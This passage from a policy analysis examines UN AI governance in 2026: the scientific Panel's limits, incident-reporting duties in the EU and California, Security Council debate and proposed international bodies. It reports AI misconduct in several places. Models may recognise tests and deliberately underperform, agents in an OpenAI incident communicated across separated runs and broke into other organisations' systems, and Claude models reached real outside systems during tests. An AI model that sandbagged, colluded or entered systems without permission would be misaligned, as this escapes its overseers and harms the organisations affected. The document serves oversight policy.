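Decisions about AI, like accidents, can affect other countries. Tanner and colleagues describe how members of Pax Silica, an American-led group on supply chains for chips and minerals, wanted reassurance about their access to American models after the US government delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Belonging to the small group had given them no say in that decision. Experts at the same meeting noted that the Safety Report's categories of risk appear in Chinese AI law, and that California's incident-reporting rules also draw on the report. Companies that change their models to comply with those laws will probably sell the same versions in countries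 that had no part in writing the report.

Small groups may also ask the wrong questions for other countries. In the more than 1,500 written submissions made before the first Dialogue, governments were the only group of contributors to rank building capacity first. Most of the other groups put safety first. A report by scientists from well-equipped countries would also tend to put safety first, while the 118 countries that the Advisory Body found were in none of seven earlier AI initiatives would have the most reason to want a focus on building capacity.

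Small groups also risk hardening into blocs. China's proposed world AI organisation had no Western and few African participants, and some of the experts feared that it and Pax Silica would encourage governments to see AI as a contest between two camps. Each camp could easily end up with its own tests, and the results might not be comparable.

The strength of these objections depends on what a group is doing. A test of whether a model can write malicious code gives the same answer whoever sits on the committee, provided that the testers publish their methods. Small groups run such tests reasonably well, and the UN has no reason to compete. But choosing which risks to study, or how much risk to accept, depends on whose losses count. A country that never agreed to a threshold may reasonably refuse to be bound by it. It makes sense for small groups to produce the measurements and for countries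 to discuss these choices at the UN, although the Dialogue meets too rarely to do that well.

At present, information passes mostly from the institutes to the Panel. The Panel can easily cite a joint test as soon as the institutes publish it. But a health ministry whose clinics work in Tigrinya has no seat in the network, so it cannot ask there for a test in that language. It could raise the problem with the Panel's co-chairs in the Assembly, but they have no laboratory to send it to.

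## What evidence can the Panel not get, and what would supply it?

The Panel has no laboratory because governments gave it no work that needs one. In resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly asked the Panel's members to assess AI by "synthesizing and analysing existing research". They may form working groups and consult outside experts informally. The resolution gives them no power to test models or demand documents, and it does not oblige companies or governments to answer their questions.

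Stronger wording would not have helped much, because an Assembly resolution cannot compel a company to do anything. Only national or EU law can make a developer hand over its records, and a treaty sometimes requires such a law. Even if the Panel met more often and wrote faster, it would still depend on what others chose to publish. The resolution does not stop people from volunteering information, though, and its clause on informal consultation seems wide enough for a government tester or a company engineer to brief the members now.

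### Why test results are hard to trust

In the United Nations report of July, the members described several reasons why even published test results can mislead.

Developers train models on huge quantities of internet text, which may include the questions and answers of published tests. A model can then score well by reproducing those answers, which makes its score a poor guide to how it would do on new questions of the same kind. Test makers therefore increasingly keep their questions private, but outside scientists then cannot check whether the questions were sensible or the marking fair.

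Tests also become too easy as models improve. Suppose a test has 200 questions, and a model can answer 95% of questions of that kind. The standard error of its score is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 200), or about 1.5 percentage points, so its score could fall between about 92% and 98% by chance. A single run could not reliably distinguish this model from one that can answer 97%. Researchers are moving towards tests in which a model has to complete a task in a working software environment. These tests stay difficult for longer, but they cost much more to build than a quiz, and few organisations have paid for them.

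Some models can recognise a test. The members warned that such a model might deliberately do worse when testers look for dangerous abilities, with or without being told to. A model that writes a working cyberattack during a test has shown that it can, but if it fails, the testers cannot be sure whether it lacked the ability or did not use it. A government deciding whether to allow a release relies mostly on such failures for reassurance, although they are less reliable evidence than successes.

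The members concluded that testers should evaluate an agent as a whole system, including its tools, surroundings and users, not the model alone. They also warned that agents working together may collude or conflict, which a test of one agent cannot reveal. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, agents in the OpenAI incident communicated across runs that were meant to stay separate. Someone who examined only one run would probably have missed this.

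Testing an agent can also cause harm. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026).

### What developers know and governments do not

Independent bodies assess medicines and aircraft to a common standard, but AI developers largely design the tests for their own models. A company can give a misleading picture without falsifying anything. If it runs 20 tests and publishes 12, readers cannot know the results of the other eight, or even that it ran them.

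Outsiders know least about models that a company has not released. These models have no customers to report faults, and independent testers usually cannot run them. Yet developers can use them internally, for instance to write code for their successors. The agents in the OpenAI incident were still in training and testing, so inspecting released products would not have caught the problem.

Developers also hold data that would help measure AI's use and economic effects. Several companies report hundreds of millions of users, but none publishes a total that can be compared across products. The Panel found that AI's effects on jobs, wages and productivity will stay hard to measure unless national statistical offices get more access to developers' data. Figures on which occupations use AI, and for what, might help explain why young American workers in jobs exposed to AI lost ground while Danish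 workers did not. A duty to report accidents would not produce these figures.

Officials also need to understand what they receive. The members found that most governments, even in advanced economies, lack the technical staff to follow the changes and adapt their rules. Public bodies compete with AI companies for the same people. As a small example, one contributor to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) has since joined California's emergency office, while two others have gone to Anthropic and OpenAI.

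The Panel suggested regional AI safety institutes and lending technical experts to regulators. Regional staff would also notice different problems. The members gave the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa that uses mobile money platforms and local languages. A test designed for American bank customers would probably miss it.

### Which incidents companies must already report

The European Union has two reporting duties at different stages. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to report serious incidents to a national authority. Providers normally have 15 days after learning of the incident, 10 if somebody has died, and 2 if it has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

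The Panel cited this duty in July, but the timetable has changed. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) reports that the European Parliament adopted a package of amendments in June. Most high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026). The reporting duty will therefore probably produce little evidence before then.

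The other duty applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". According to Mills, the Office's enforcement powers over these models date from 2 August 2026. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the research group GovAI, says that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. But GovAI points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with one another.

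California's SB 53 did not cover the same incident. Officials said the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law as passed in 2025 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, which probably explains the decision. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). New York and Illinois have also enacted laws that include incident reporting (American Enterprise Institute, 2026, *Regulating the Frontier*).

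The OECD's incident monitor has the widest geographical scope, gathering news stories about AI incidents from around the world. Its source of information is also the weakest, because it includes only what journalists have reported. MIT maintains another independent database.

| Scheme | Who must tell whom | Deadline | Position in December 2026 | What the Panel can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Providers tell national authorities | 2 to 15 days | Most systems have until 2 December 2027 to comply | Only what authorities publish |
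| EU, most capable general-purpose models | Developers tell the AI Office | "Without undue delay" | AI Office can enforce since 2 August 2026 | Only what the Office publishes |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models tell the state's emergency office | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 | Yearly anonymised summary, starting in 2027 |
| OECD incident monitor | Nobody has a duty to report | None | Running | Everything, because it is public |

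None of these schemes requires anyone to report anything to the Panel. The public learned of this year's incidents from companies, victims, independent researchers and government testers, and GovAI takes this as a sign of serious gaps in the existing duties.

### A common definition of an incident

At the Security Council on 23 September, Bengio called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The Panel makes no recommendations, so this appears to be his own proposal.

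Governments could start from the OECD's 2024 definitions. The OECD defined an AI incident as an event in which an AI system leads to actual harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of human rights, and a "hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The difficult choice is whether companies should have to report hazards too.

GovAI recommends that AI companies report near misses, and that the duty to report cover training, testing and internal use. Near misses are more common than disasters and can reveal the same faults before anybody is hurt. But a company that runs huge numbers of agent tests will see a lot of odd behaviour, and an understaffed authority could easily overlook one alarming report among thousands of trivial ones. A sensible compromise would be to require a report within a few days whenever an agent gets into a system without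 permission, even if it does no harm, and a quarterly summary of lesser events.

Developers should report to a national authority, because only a government can penalise them for not reporting. The authority could then send the Panel a summary within a few weeks, without company secrets. The Panel can wait that long, but it needs reports from many countries in the same format so that members can look for patterns no single country would see. National law would require developers to report, but sending summaries to the Panel would depend on a promise between governments unless they wrote it into a treaty.

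Aviation already works in a similar way. The country where an aircraft crashes notifies the countries that registered, designed and built it, and investigators normally circulate a preliminary report within 30 days. Qinghua Lu, a member of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, cited aviation, medicine and cybersecurity in the Panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) as fields that had learned from incident reporting and independent scrutiny, but warned that their practices may not be enough for more autonomous agents. One difference is that crash investigators usually know whose aircraft was involved, while the source of an AI agent can be unclear. Hugging Face knew about an intruder before OpenAI confirmed whose agents were responsible. GovAI therefore wants rules on which records developers must keep and more reliable ways to trace agents.

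Companies may also report less if a report can be used against them in court. GovAI suggests trying "safe harbor" arrangements, which would protect companies that report early and candidly. These arrangements could coexist with the greater liability that Tucker and colleagues want companies to face, if the protection covers only the report. A victim could still sue over the damage, using other evidence, and a company that hid the incident would lose the protection.

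The greatest obstacle is political. The United States opposes the Panel and is home to many of the developers, so it is unlikely to promise regular summaries. The EU's AI Office is a more realistic source, because American companies that sell their models in Europe have to report to it. EU confidentiality rules would probably limit the Office to sharing aggregated or anonymised information, but that would still be more than the Panel gets now.

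### Rapid warnings

Xinhua reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the Security Council for rapid systems to report and classify incidents, and for secure channels through which governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure could share information about new threats. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a notification system for incidents that matter to global security.

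Warnings like these have to arrive within hours or days. A company that found its AI agent in a power grid's systems would tell its own government and the grid's operator, and the government would alert others that used the same software. Today the company would often report this voluntarily or under ordinary cybersecurity law. A warning could be a false alarm, or it could leak and reveal an unrepaired flaw to attackers.

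The Panel should not be on this channel because it cannot repair anything, and four of its 40 members work mainly for large technology firms, which should not get early news of a rival's weaknesses. An authority could instead send the Panel the file within 30 days after engineers fix the flaw, which would delay the Panel somewhat but endanger nobody.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, suggested making companies share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. Outsiders could then check a company's account instead of relying on its summary. But a trace can also contain passwords, personal data and a working method of attack, so publishing it immediately would be reckless. Someone also has to read the trace, and it can be long. Stanciuc reported that Hugging Face's own timeline of the July intrusion lists about 17,600 actions over five days. Giving redacted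 traces to approved researchers would be safer, and the Panel could cite their findings.

### Deeper access for independent evaluators

Most outsiders can only type questions into a closed model and read the answers. The Panel described a more revealing method, in which researchers train a second program on the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it works) to predict whether the model is being honest. Outsiders can use this method on a closed model only if the developer gives them access to its activations.

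Evaluators such as METR get this kind of access by agreement. The developer opens its systems, and the evaluator reports to the developer and then publishes what the agreement allows. The developer can refuse, delay or redact. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's October assessment. An evaluator also has an incentive to soften its criticism to protect its future access, though this doesn't imply that METR has done so.

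Lawmakers could reduce the problem by requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents, as GovAI recommends. The investigators would report to a regulator after a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, and publish a version of their report with secrets removed. Ziosi describes California's approach as a mixture of trust and checking, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies verify what they say. This suits a field in which companies have most of the expertise, but it works only if the public bodies can hire enough people to check.

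Wider access also increases the risk of theft, because each outside team gives thieves another possible route to the model. Evaluators could work on the developer's premises or on computers it controls, but the developer could then see what they were looking for.

The Panel could, without new powers, publish a list of the information its members need to rely on an evaluation, such as the tools the model had, the number of attempts, and whether the developer removed any results. The list would be about evidence, so it should fit the Panel's mandate.

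### Using the safety institutes' results

AI safety institutes are the most obvious source of tests on models the public cannot yet use. An institute tells its own government and the developer first, and the Panel sees only what the institute decides to publish. Governments could instruct their institutes to publish a two-page summary of the test conditions and main results on the day a model comes out. An instruction from a minister might be enough where the agreement with the developer allows it.

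Some results would have to stay secret, because a detailed account of how a model helped make a weapon would help others repeat it. National interest could also distort the summaries. An institute may hesitate to embarrass a company that its government considers a strategic asset, and a government may be happy to publicise the faults of a foreign model. The Panel could compare results from several countries if the institutes tested the same model in similar conditions.

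Institute staff could also brief the Panel privately under the clause on informal consultation. These briefings could begin immediately, but members could not cite what they heard. If the Panel relied on them, readers would have to trust conclusions based on evidence they could not see, and critics already consider the Panel opaque. Private briefings are more useful for helping members decide what to ask than for supporting a finding.

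### Watching between reports

The Panel listed continuous measurement among the responses to these testing problems. This means tracking how AI behaves after release, with real users and real tasks. Developers could supply anonymised usage data, and users could report faults. But there is no common standard for analysing usage without invading privacy, and the data would not cover downloaded open-weight models.

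The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes watching for loss of control with indications and warning, a method intelligence agencies use for things they cannot observe directly. Analysts decide in advance which signs would precede an event, check them regularly and raise the alarm when enough of them change. For the Panel, these signs might include agents crossing network boundaries in tests, or models behaving differently once testers remove clues that they are being tested.

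The Panel's secretariat could collect such signs each month from developers, evaluators and regulators, and members could start a thematic brief when several signs worsened. The EU's AI Office has done something comparable. In November it presented a stocktake of capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to an advisory forum, according to Uuk. Nobody has a duty to give the Panel this information, and donors would have to fund the staff for this work.

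Uneven disclosure would also make incident counts misleading. A company that publishes all its incidents will look more dangerous than one that publishes none. Until every large developer reports on the same terms, a rising count might mean that AI has become less safe or only that companies are reporting more of their incidents.

### One incident by two routes

Suppose during a company's internal testing, an agent running on an unreleased model gets into the network of a water utility in another country and copies engineering files. Nobody is hurt and the water keeps running. The company's staff discover the intrusion on day 0.

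The company might not currently have to report this as an AI incident. California's definition requires an injury in a case like this, and the company could argue that the EU's duties do not apply to a model it has not put on the market. The example therefore assumes that the company eventually makes a voluntary statement. Under the alternative, companies would have to notify a national authority whenever an agent enters an outside system without permission, and the authority would promise to inform the Panel. Every duration in the table is an assumption.

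| Step | Today | With a reporting duty |
|---|---|---|
| The company tells someone outside | 60 days: it investigates, consults its lawyers and publishes a statement | 5 days: it sends a first notice to the authority |
| Someone checks its account | 45 days: an evaluator negotiates access and publishes its findings | 30 days: the authority examines records it has a right to see |
| The evidence reaches the Panel | 7 days: staff find the publications and circulate them | 10 days: the authority removes secrets and sends a summary |
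| Total | 112 days | 45 days |

If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they would about double in the 112 days that today's route takes, but grow only 1.3-fold in the 45 days under the duty. The shorter delay could also get the findings to governments in time for their meeting. If the company discovered the incident on 1 January 2027 and the Panel needed 30 days to write a brief, the brief would come out on about 23 May by today's route, perhaps after the Dialogue had ended, and in mid-March with the duty.

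The result depends mostly on the company's first decision. If it published a statement after five days, today's route would take 57 days, only 12 more than the route with a reporting duty. The duty therefore saves little time with a candid company. If the company said nothing and the utility never noticed the intruder, the evidence would not reach the Panel at all, however quickly its members could write.

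## What have governments done with the UN's assessments?

Governments have talked a great deal about the Panel's findings but do not appear to have adopted any binding rules because of them. In the five months after the Preliminary Report, they discussed it in Geneva, heard one of the Panel's co-chairs in the Security Council, and raised AI in two thirds of their speeches to the General Assembly. Their next joint text on AI governance is meant to inform a review in September 2027.

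### How the Dialogue works

The Dialogue's mandate is "to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned", as quoted in CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. This wording does not give the Dialogue power to adopt rules. Every member state may take part. Companies, researchers and civil society groups can register for each session, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*.

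The Panel must present its findings at every session. In Geneva it was scheduled for one hour on the first morning, between a 70-minute opening ceremony and three hours of high-level speeches, according to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Even without a presentation, an hour would have allowed each of the 163 delegations only 22 seconds to speak, so few governments can have questioned a finding there.

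Delegates then split into sessions on four themes: AI's opportunities and implications, the divides between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight. An unofficial United Nations transcript shows the organisers hoped these sessions would produce "possible priority actions" for the co-chairs' summary. The co-chairs, two ambassadors, write the summary in their own names, so it does not commit any government.

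### What came out of Geneva

Sources disagree about attendance. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists delegations from 163 countries, and CADE reports more than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants. Tanner and colleagues wrote that all 193 member states took part, but that is the number the UN invited. The UN's count of delegations is probably the most reliable. The EU figure may include people in Geneva for the other AI events that week.

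The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the meeting after six months of consultations. Aneja and Gupta (2026), of the research group Digital Futures Lab, report in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa and that civil society sent the largest share. A senior adviser from the White House science office spoke, mostly about adoption and economic growth, although Aneja and Gupta write of "the absence of the United States". The US delegation was very junior for a country that hosts so many frontier developers.

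The co-chairs published their summary in September, at least eight weeks after the meeting. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four areas in which they saw "emerging convergence":

1. AI holds promise for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity, "not access alone".
2. Gaps in computing power, data and skills still decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
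3. Developers and governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers "a distinctive convening platform".

The first of these four areas is very similar to the Panel's main argument in July, that connecting people to AI will not close the divide, and is the clearest sign of the Panel's influence. The Panel had also found that people lack reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems, but none of the four areas mentions frontier models, agents or loss of control. The fourth is also modest. Guterres had opened the meeting by calling for a global governance system, but the co-chairs claimed agreement only that the UN is a good place to meet.

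The summary also records that governments still disagree on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", meaning what the rules should cover, which problems come first and who should be in charge. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes this passage.

According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, some participants asked for red lines in the summary, including bans on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and AI that makes chemical or biological threats worse. The four areas of convergence contain no bans.

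Aneja and Gupta argue that most of the harms under discussion were well documented before the Geneva talks began, and that the UN has no legal authority to turn the talks into enforceable commitments. They suggest that the Dialogue separate questions that still need debate from harms that researchers have already established, and set out what it expects companies to do about those harms. The UN would need no new powers to do this. The Panel could help by stating which findings it considers settled, but it would first have to grade its evidence, which it did not do in July.

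### The Security Council takes up frontier AI

France held the Council's presidency in September 2026 and called a ministerial briefing on AI for the 23rd. The Center on International Cooperation describes it as the Council's first meeting to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable systems. The Council had debated AI before, including in September 2025, as a United Nations record of that meeting shows.

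The four outside speakers were Bengio, Altman of OpenAI, Amodei of Anthropic and Delangue of Hugging Face. Bengio called the dangers "real and imminent", and Amodei said that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Delangue, whose company had suffered the July intrusion, was the least alarmed about AI itself. Xinhua reported that he warned against letting fear and science-fiction imagery drive decisions. He worried that only a few companies and countries would have powerful AI.

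The table lists the five permanent members' positions, as reported by Xinhua and The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

| Government | What its representative argued |
|---|---|
| France | AI's abilities should not outrun people's ability to understand, evaluate and control the risks, and states should write rules together at the UN |
| United Kingdom | Governments must ensure that AI is safe and that companies are transparent, because the full benefits depend on regulation |
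| United States | Rapid progress is no reason to pause, and international controls are unacceptable |
| China | AI should be "a shared asset for all humanity", companies should accept public oversight, and no power should seek "digital hegemony" |
| Russia | People must keep control of AI, but each state should decide how, and any talks should be between governments and proceed by consensus |

Russia and the United States are closer here than their voting suggests, since both want to keep controls national. They differ mainly over forums. Russia will negotiate at the UN as long as nobody can outvote it. Two months later, it sponsored the Assembly draft that the United States opposed.

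Britain wants global AI rules but also wants to stay close to Washington. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, used his first UN speech to announce an AI defence partnership with the United States and to press for global AI rules through the G20, an approach Trump rejects.

France also had to explain why AI was the Council's business. It argued that AI is a matter of international peace and security because it gives more people expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons. The Council can use its strongest powers only if it finds a threat to the peace. Liberia, an elected member, agreed with France. Its ambassador said that the Council could not wait for a total collapse before organising a defence, though he also warned against over-regulation.

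The Council made no such finding. Neither Xinhua nor The News International mentions a resolution or a joint statement, and the United States could have vetoed any resolution. The briefers made proposals on incident reporting, common tests and other matters, but the Council did not act on them.

When Guterres returned to the Council on 24 November, he asked for common baselines for frontier systems, common methods to verify risks, and a multilateral risk-management framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). According to a United Nations transcript, he had already called for the baselines and verification methods in Geneva in July. He had called for the framework in the general debate in September. By the end of November, governments had still not agreed to negotiate any of the three.

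### The American case against global governance

Trump told the Assembly that his country "totally rejects" what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He said his government would encourage the technology and watch it closely. A year earlier, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had taken the same position in the Council, saying the UN would not dictate American AI policy. Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* gives a sympathetic account of that speech.

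This side has good arguments. If the General Assembly regulates AI badly, Americans cannot vote out its majority as they could their own government. Most states in that majority have no frontier developer, so they would lose little if a rule slowed one down. International rules are also slow to write and amend, so a definition agreed in 2027 might fit the models of 2029 poorly. If some countries obeyed an agreement while others secretly broke it, those that broke it would gain the lead.

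Countries can oversee AI without global rules. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the US government up to 30 days' access to new frontier models before release, according to Tanner and colleagues. No UN body has a similar arrangement. The United States also has allies in its approach. At its Pax Silica summit that month, 34 other countries signed a statement favouring growth. But the arrangement has weaknesses, because companies can decline to take part and the order does not specify what officials should test during those 30 days.

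### The case for it

Supporters of global governance point out that AI failures cross borders. OpenAI's agents got into another company's systems and, in a separate incident, those of an Australian health statistics service. No Australian law could have made OpenAI train its models differently. A national regulator also answers to its own public, so it has less reason to worry about harm abroad.

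Guterres told the Council in November that commercial interests and rivalry between states had set off an uncontrolled AI race. A company or country that slows down alone falls behind, so even those who would prefer to be careful may not dare to. An agreement that covered the main rivals would remove that disadvantage. Altman, who runs one of the competing companies, told the Council that rival countries had cooperated before when faced with a powerful new technology.

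The argument from consent is that most states have had little say in AI systems that will shape their economies, and the UN is the only forum where they all have a seat. But global rules would achieve little without the United States and China, and states would need a way to check each other's compliance, which they do not yet have for AI.

Guterres compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which people trust because governments hold the makers to account. The UN's aviation agency still cannot ground a plane after some eighty years, so a supporter of an AI body could say that shared standards need not turn into world government. An American official could reply that the UN's shipping agency once dealt mainly with safety and now proposes to charge ships for their emissions. Much of the dispute is about which agency an AI body would resemble, and its founding text could partly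 settle that by limiting its powers.

### What developing countries want

For many developing countries, this argument is less urgent than getting the computers, data and trained people to use AI at all. Governments ranked capacity-building first in the consultations before Geneva, and it is prominent in two of the four areas of convergence. More than one participant at a private meeting of experts, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, saw Geneva as the first real opportunity for these governments to shape AI governance.

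But their leaders do not all ask for the same thing. Brazil's president, Lula, told the Assembly that failing to regulate large technology companies would be "an unforgivable historical omission", and Liberia wanted the Security Council to act early. Capacity and safety also overlap, because a ministry with its own specialists can both use a company's products and check its claims.

Aneja and Gupta object to the assumption that more access is always good. They call AI "a brittle and risky technology" and ask who profits when it spreads, and whether it works in development projects at all. The Panel's evidence partly supports them. The Tigrinya translation errors show that a badly adapted tool can endanger patients, although the eye screening in India shows that AI can save people's sight when it is well supported. A fund that paid only for computers would probably produce more badly adapted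 tools.

Delay does less harm to findings about capacity than to findings about frontier models, because a shortage of engineers in 2026 will mostly still be there in 2028. Governments agree that the lack of capacity is a problem, but a lack of money is holding back efforts to fix it. The fund that Guterres wants has not opened.

### Has the Panel influenced anybody?

In the general debate of September 2026, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI. This shows that AI has become a subject for presidents and prime ministers, but it is weak evidence of the Panel's influence. Most leaders would probably have mentioned AI without the Panel, because chatbots were already in everyday use and AI agents had been breaking into other organisations' systems that summer.

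Lula's speech is better evidence, because he named the Panel and accused technology companies of bypassing it. In Geneva, the EU's representative stressed that a credible, independent scientific baseline was needed. Participants in the private meeting thought the Panel's report had moved the UN's discussion beyond capacity-building into safety and security. Macron said countries must "build the capacity to audit these models" instead of relying on a few private actors. His view fits the Panel's finding that developers largely design their own safety tests, but he could easily have reached it without reading the report.

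The Panel's brief on loss of control gave Bengio a recent, documented case to present to the Security Council. The brief probably didn't prompt the meeting, because France must have planned a ministerial session well before it came out.

None of this has produced a binding result. The Assembly committee's text on AI governance was non-binding, and it still drew 57 votes against. But five months is a short time to judge by. The parties to the ozone treaty took almost three years to move from their first limits on CFCs to a complete phase-out.

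### Measuring the decision lag

The decision lag ends when governments make a decision that uses an assessment. They have not yet done so with the Preliminary Report, so the table shows the time to the next dates on the diplomatic calendar. The last two columns show how much AI time horizons would grow by each date.

| Assessment | Next occasion | Wait | Growth if horizons double every 7 months | Growth if they double every 3.6 months |
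|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary Report, 1 July 2026 | Second Dialogue, 3 May 2027 | 10 months | 2.7 times | 7 times |
| Preliminary Report, 1 July 2026 | Review of the Global Digital Compact, September 2027 | 14 months | 4 times | 15 times |
| Brief on loss of control, 21 September 2026 | Second Dialogue, 3 May 2027 | 7½ months | 2.1 times | 4.2 times |
| Brief on loss of control, 21 September 2026 | Review of the Global Digital Compact, September 2027 | 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times |

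The Panel can get a document to a meeting within days, as it did in July and September. Nearly all of the wait shown in the table is due to the meeting schedule. The Assembly's president appointed the new co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, on 16 October, 101 days after the Geneva meeting ended. That left them six and a half months to prepare for the New York meeting.

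The Panel's next annual report should shorten the lag. If it comes out by early May, governments will have evidence about four months old at the September review. But the co-chairs must choose themes and consult governments before the report comes out, using only the 2026 documents. The Center on International Cooperation urges them to use the Panel's work to guide these consultations. If the Panel's co-chairs briefed the Assembly in February, they could correct the oldest figures while governments were still deciding what to discuss.

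### What "common understandings" could bind

The new co-chairs must hold intergovernmental consultations "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance, as an input to the September review. This is harder than their predecessors' task because governments must accept the same wording, whereas a summary can list opposing views.

Such a text would not bind states or companies, so it could not make OpenAI report an incident, or make China or the United States open a laboratory to inspectors. It also could not cover military AI, which the founding resolution excludes.

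The UN could still change its own work in response, since the General Assembly controls its budget and subsidiary bodies. If governments named incident reporting as a priority, for example, the Assembly could ask the Secretariat to publish a standard reporting form and could pay for staff to handle the reports. National lawmakers might then copy the form. The Assembly could also give the Panel regular funding or ask it for a brief on a particular question.

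The Dialogue's future also depends on the review. The UN describes the Dialogue as a yearly event, but participants whose views Tanner and colleagues summarised said its present mandate covers only one more meeting. The Panel's members serve until February 2029, so without a renewal they would keep writing reports for more than a year after the Dialogue had stopped meeting.

The need for agreement gives any determined government considerable influence over the text. The co-chairs could keep every government's support with wording as general as the four areas from Geneva. A narrower text with a few specific tasks would be more useful, even if the United States didn't join, but its supporters would have to accept a vote and a visible split.

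### A new Secretary-General

The UN may enter 2027 without having chosen its next secretary-general. António Guterres leaves office on 31 December after ten years, and on 4 December the Security Council had still not agreed on which of eight candidates should succeed him, according to Arab News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). The General Assembly appoints the secretary-general, but only on the Council's recommendation, and each permanent member of the Council can veto a candidate.

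Hickok and colleagues call the choice of the next Secretary-General critical for AI governance, and the Secretary-General's powers over the Panel support this view. The next Secretary-General will run the office that coordinates the Panel's secretariat and decide how hard to push for the AI fund. Unless the rules change, whoever holds the post when the Panel members' terms end will also propose the list of their successors. The United States, which voted against the current members, can therefore veto the person likely to propose the next ones. Even someone who starts on 1 January will have only four months before the Dialogue opens in New York.

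## Which new international bodies have been proposed to act on the risks?

Neither the Panel, which publishes reports, nor the Dialogue, which is a forum for discussion, can stop a company from training a dangerous model. Scientists, companies and governments have proposed bodies that could, or that might at least bring countries closer to agreeing on limits. Most of the proposals are modeled on older institutions, which took a long time to build.

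| Proposal for AI | Model | From proposal to legal force | What came later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection agency | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | 1953 to 1957 | Wider rights to look for undeclared nuclear work, 1997 |
| Certification of countries' rules | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | 1944 to 1947 | Compulsory safety audits of states, 1999 |
| Licensing of frontier models | American approval of new medicines | 1933 to 1938 | Proof that a medicine works, 1962 |
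| Joint laboratory | CERN, the European physics laboratory | 1949 to 1954 | First accelerator, 1957 |
| Treaty on forbidden uses | Biological Weapons Convention | 1968 to 1975 | Still no inspectors |

At this rate, a body that governments formally proposed in 2027 would open between 2030 and 2034, and might wait decades for the powers it needed most.

### An inspection agency on the nuclear model

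In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for "something like an IAEA". OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) describes an international authority that would oversee every project above a set level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how they deployed a model. Smaller models would need no licence or audit, and each country would still decide what an AI may say.

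Such an agency would have to know where the large data centres are and what runs on them, and its inspectors would need a legal right to enter. Only a treaty can give them that right in every country. The treaty would achieve little unless the United States and China ratified it, and US ratification requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

The Advisory Body did not recommend an agency in 2024, saying that treaty obligations were lacking, the case for an agency was unproven and governments lacked interest. It accepted that states might have to consider one if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. The OpenAI incident has since strengthened the case, but treaty obligations and government interest are still lacking.

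The nuclear comparison is also flawed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which accounts for most of the IAEA's inspection work, does not require the five recognised nuclear powers to open their weapons programmes to inspectors. They admit inspectors only to civilian sites on lists they draw up themselves. An AI body that closely copied these rules would inspect countries such as Brazil but exempt the United States and China, which build nearly all frontier models.

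Great powers have sometimes accepted more intrusive oversight. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other inspect their missile bases, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which binds both the United States and China, lets inspectors into private chemical plants. But in both cases governments had first decided to give up the weapons, and inspectors checked that they had. No government has decided what AI companies must give up, so an inspection agency founded today would have nothing to check.

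### Certifying countries' rules

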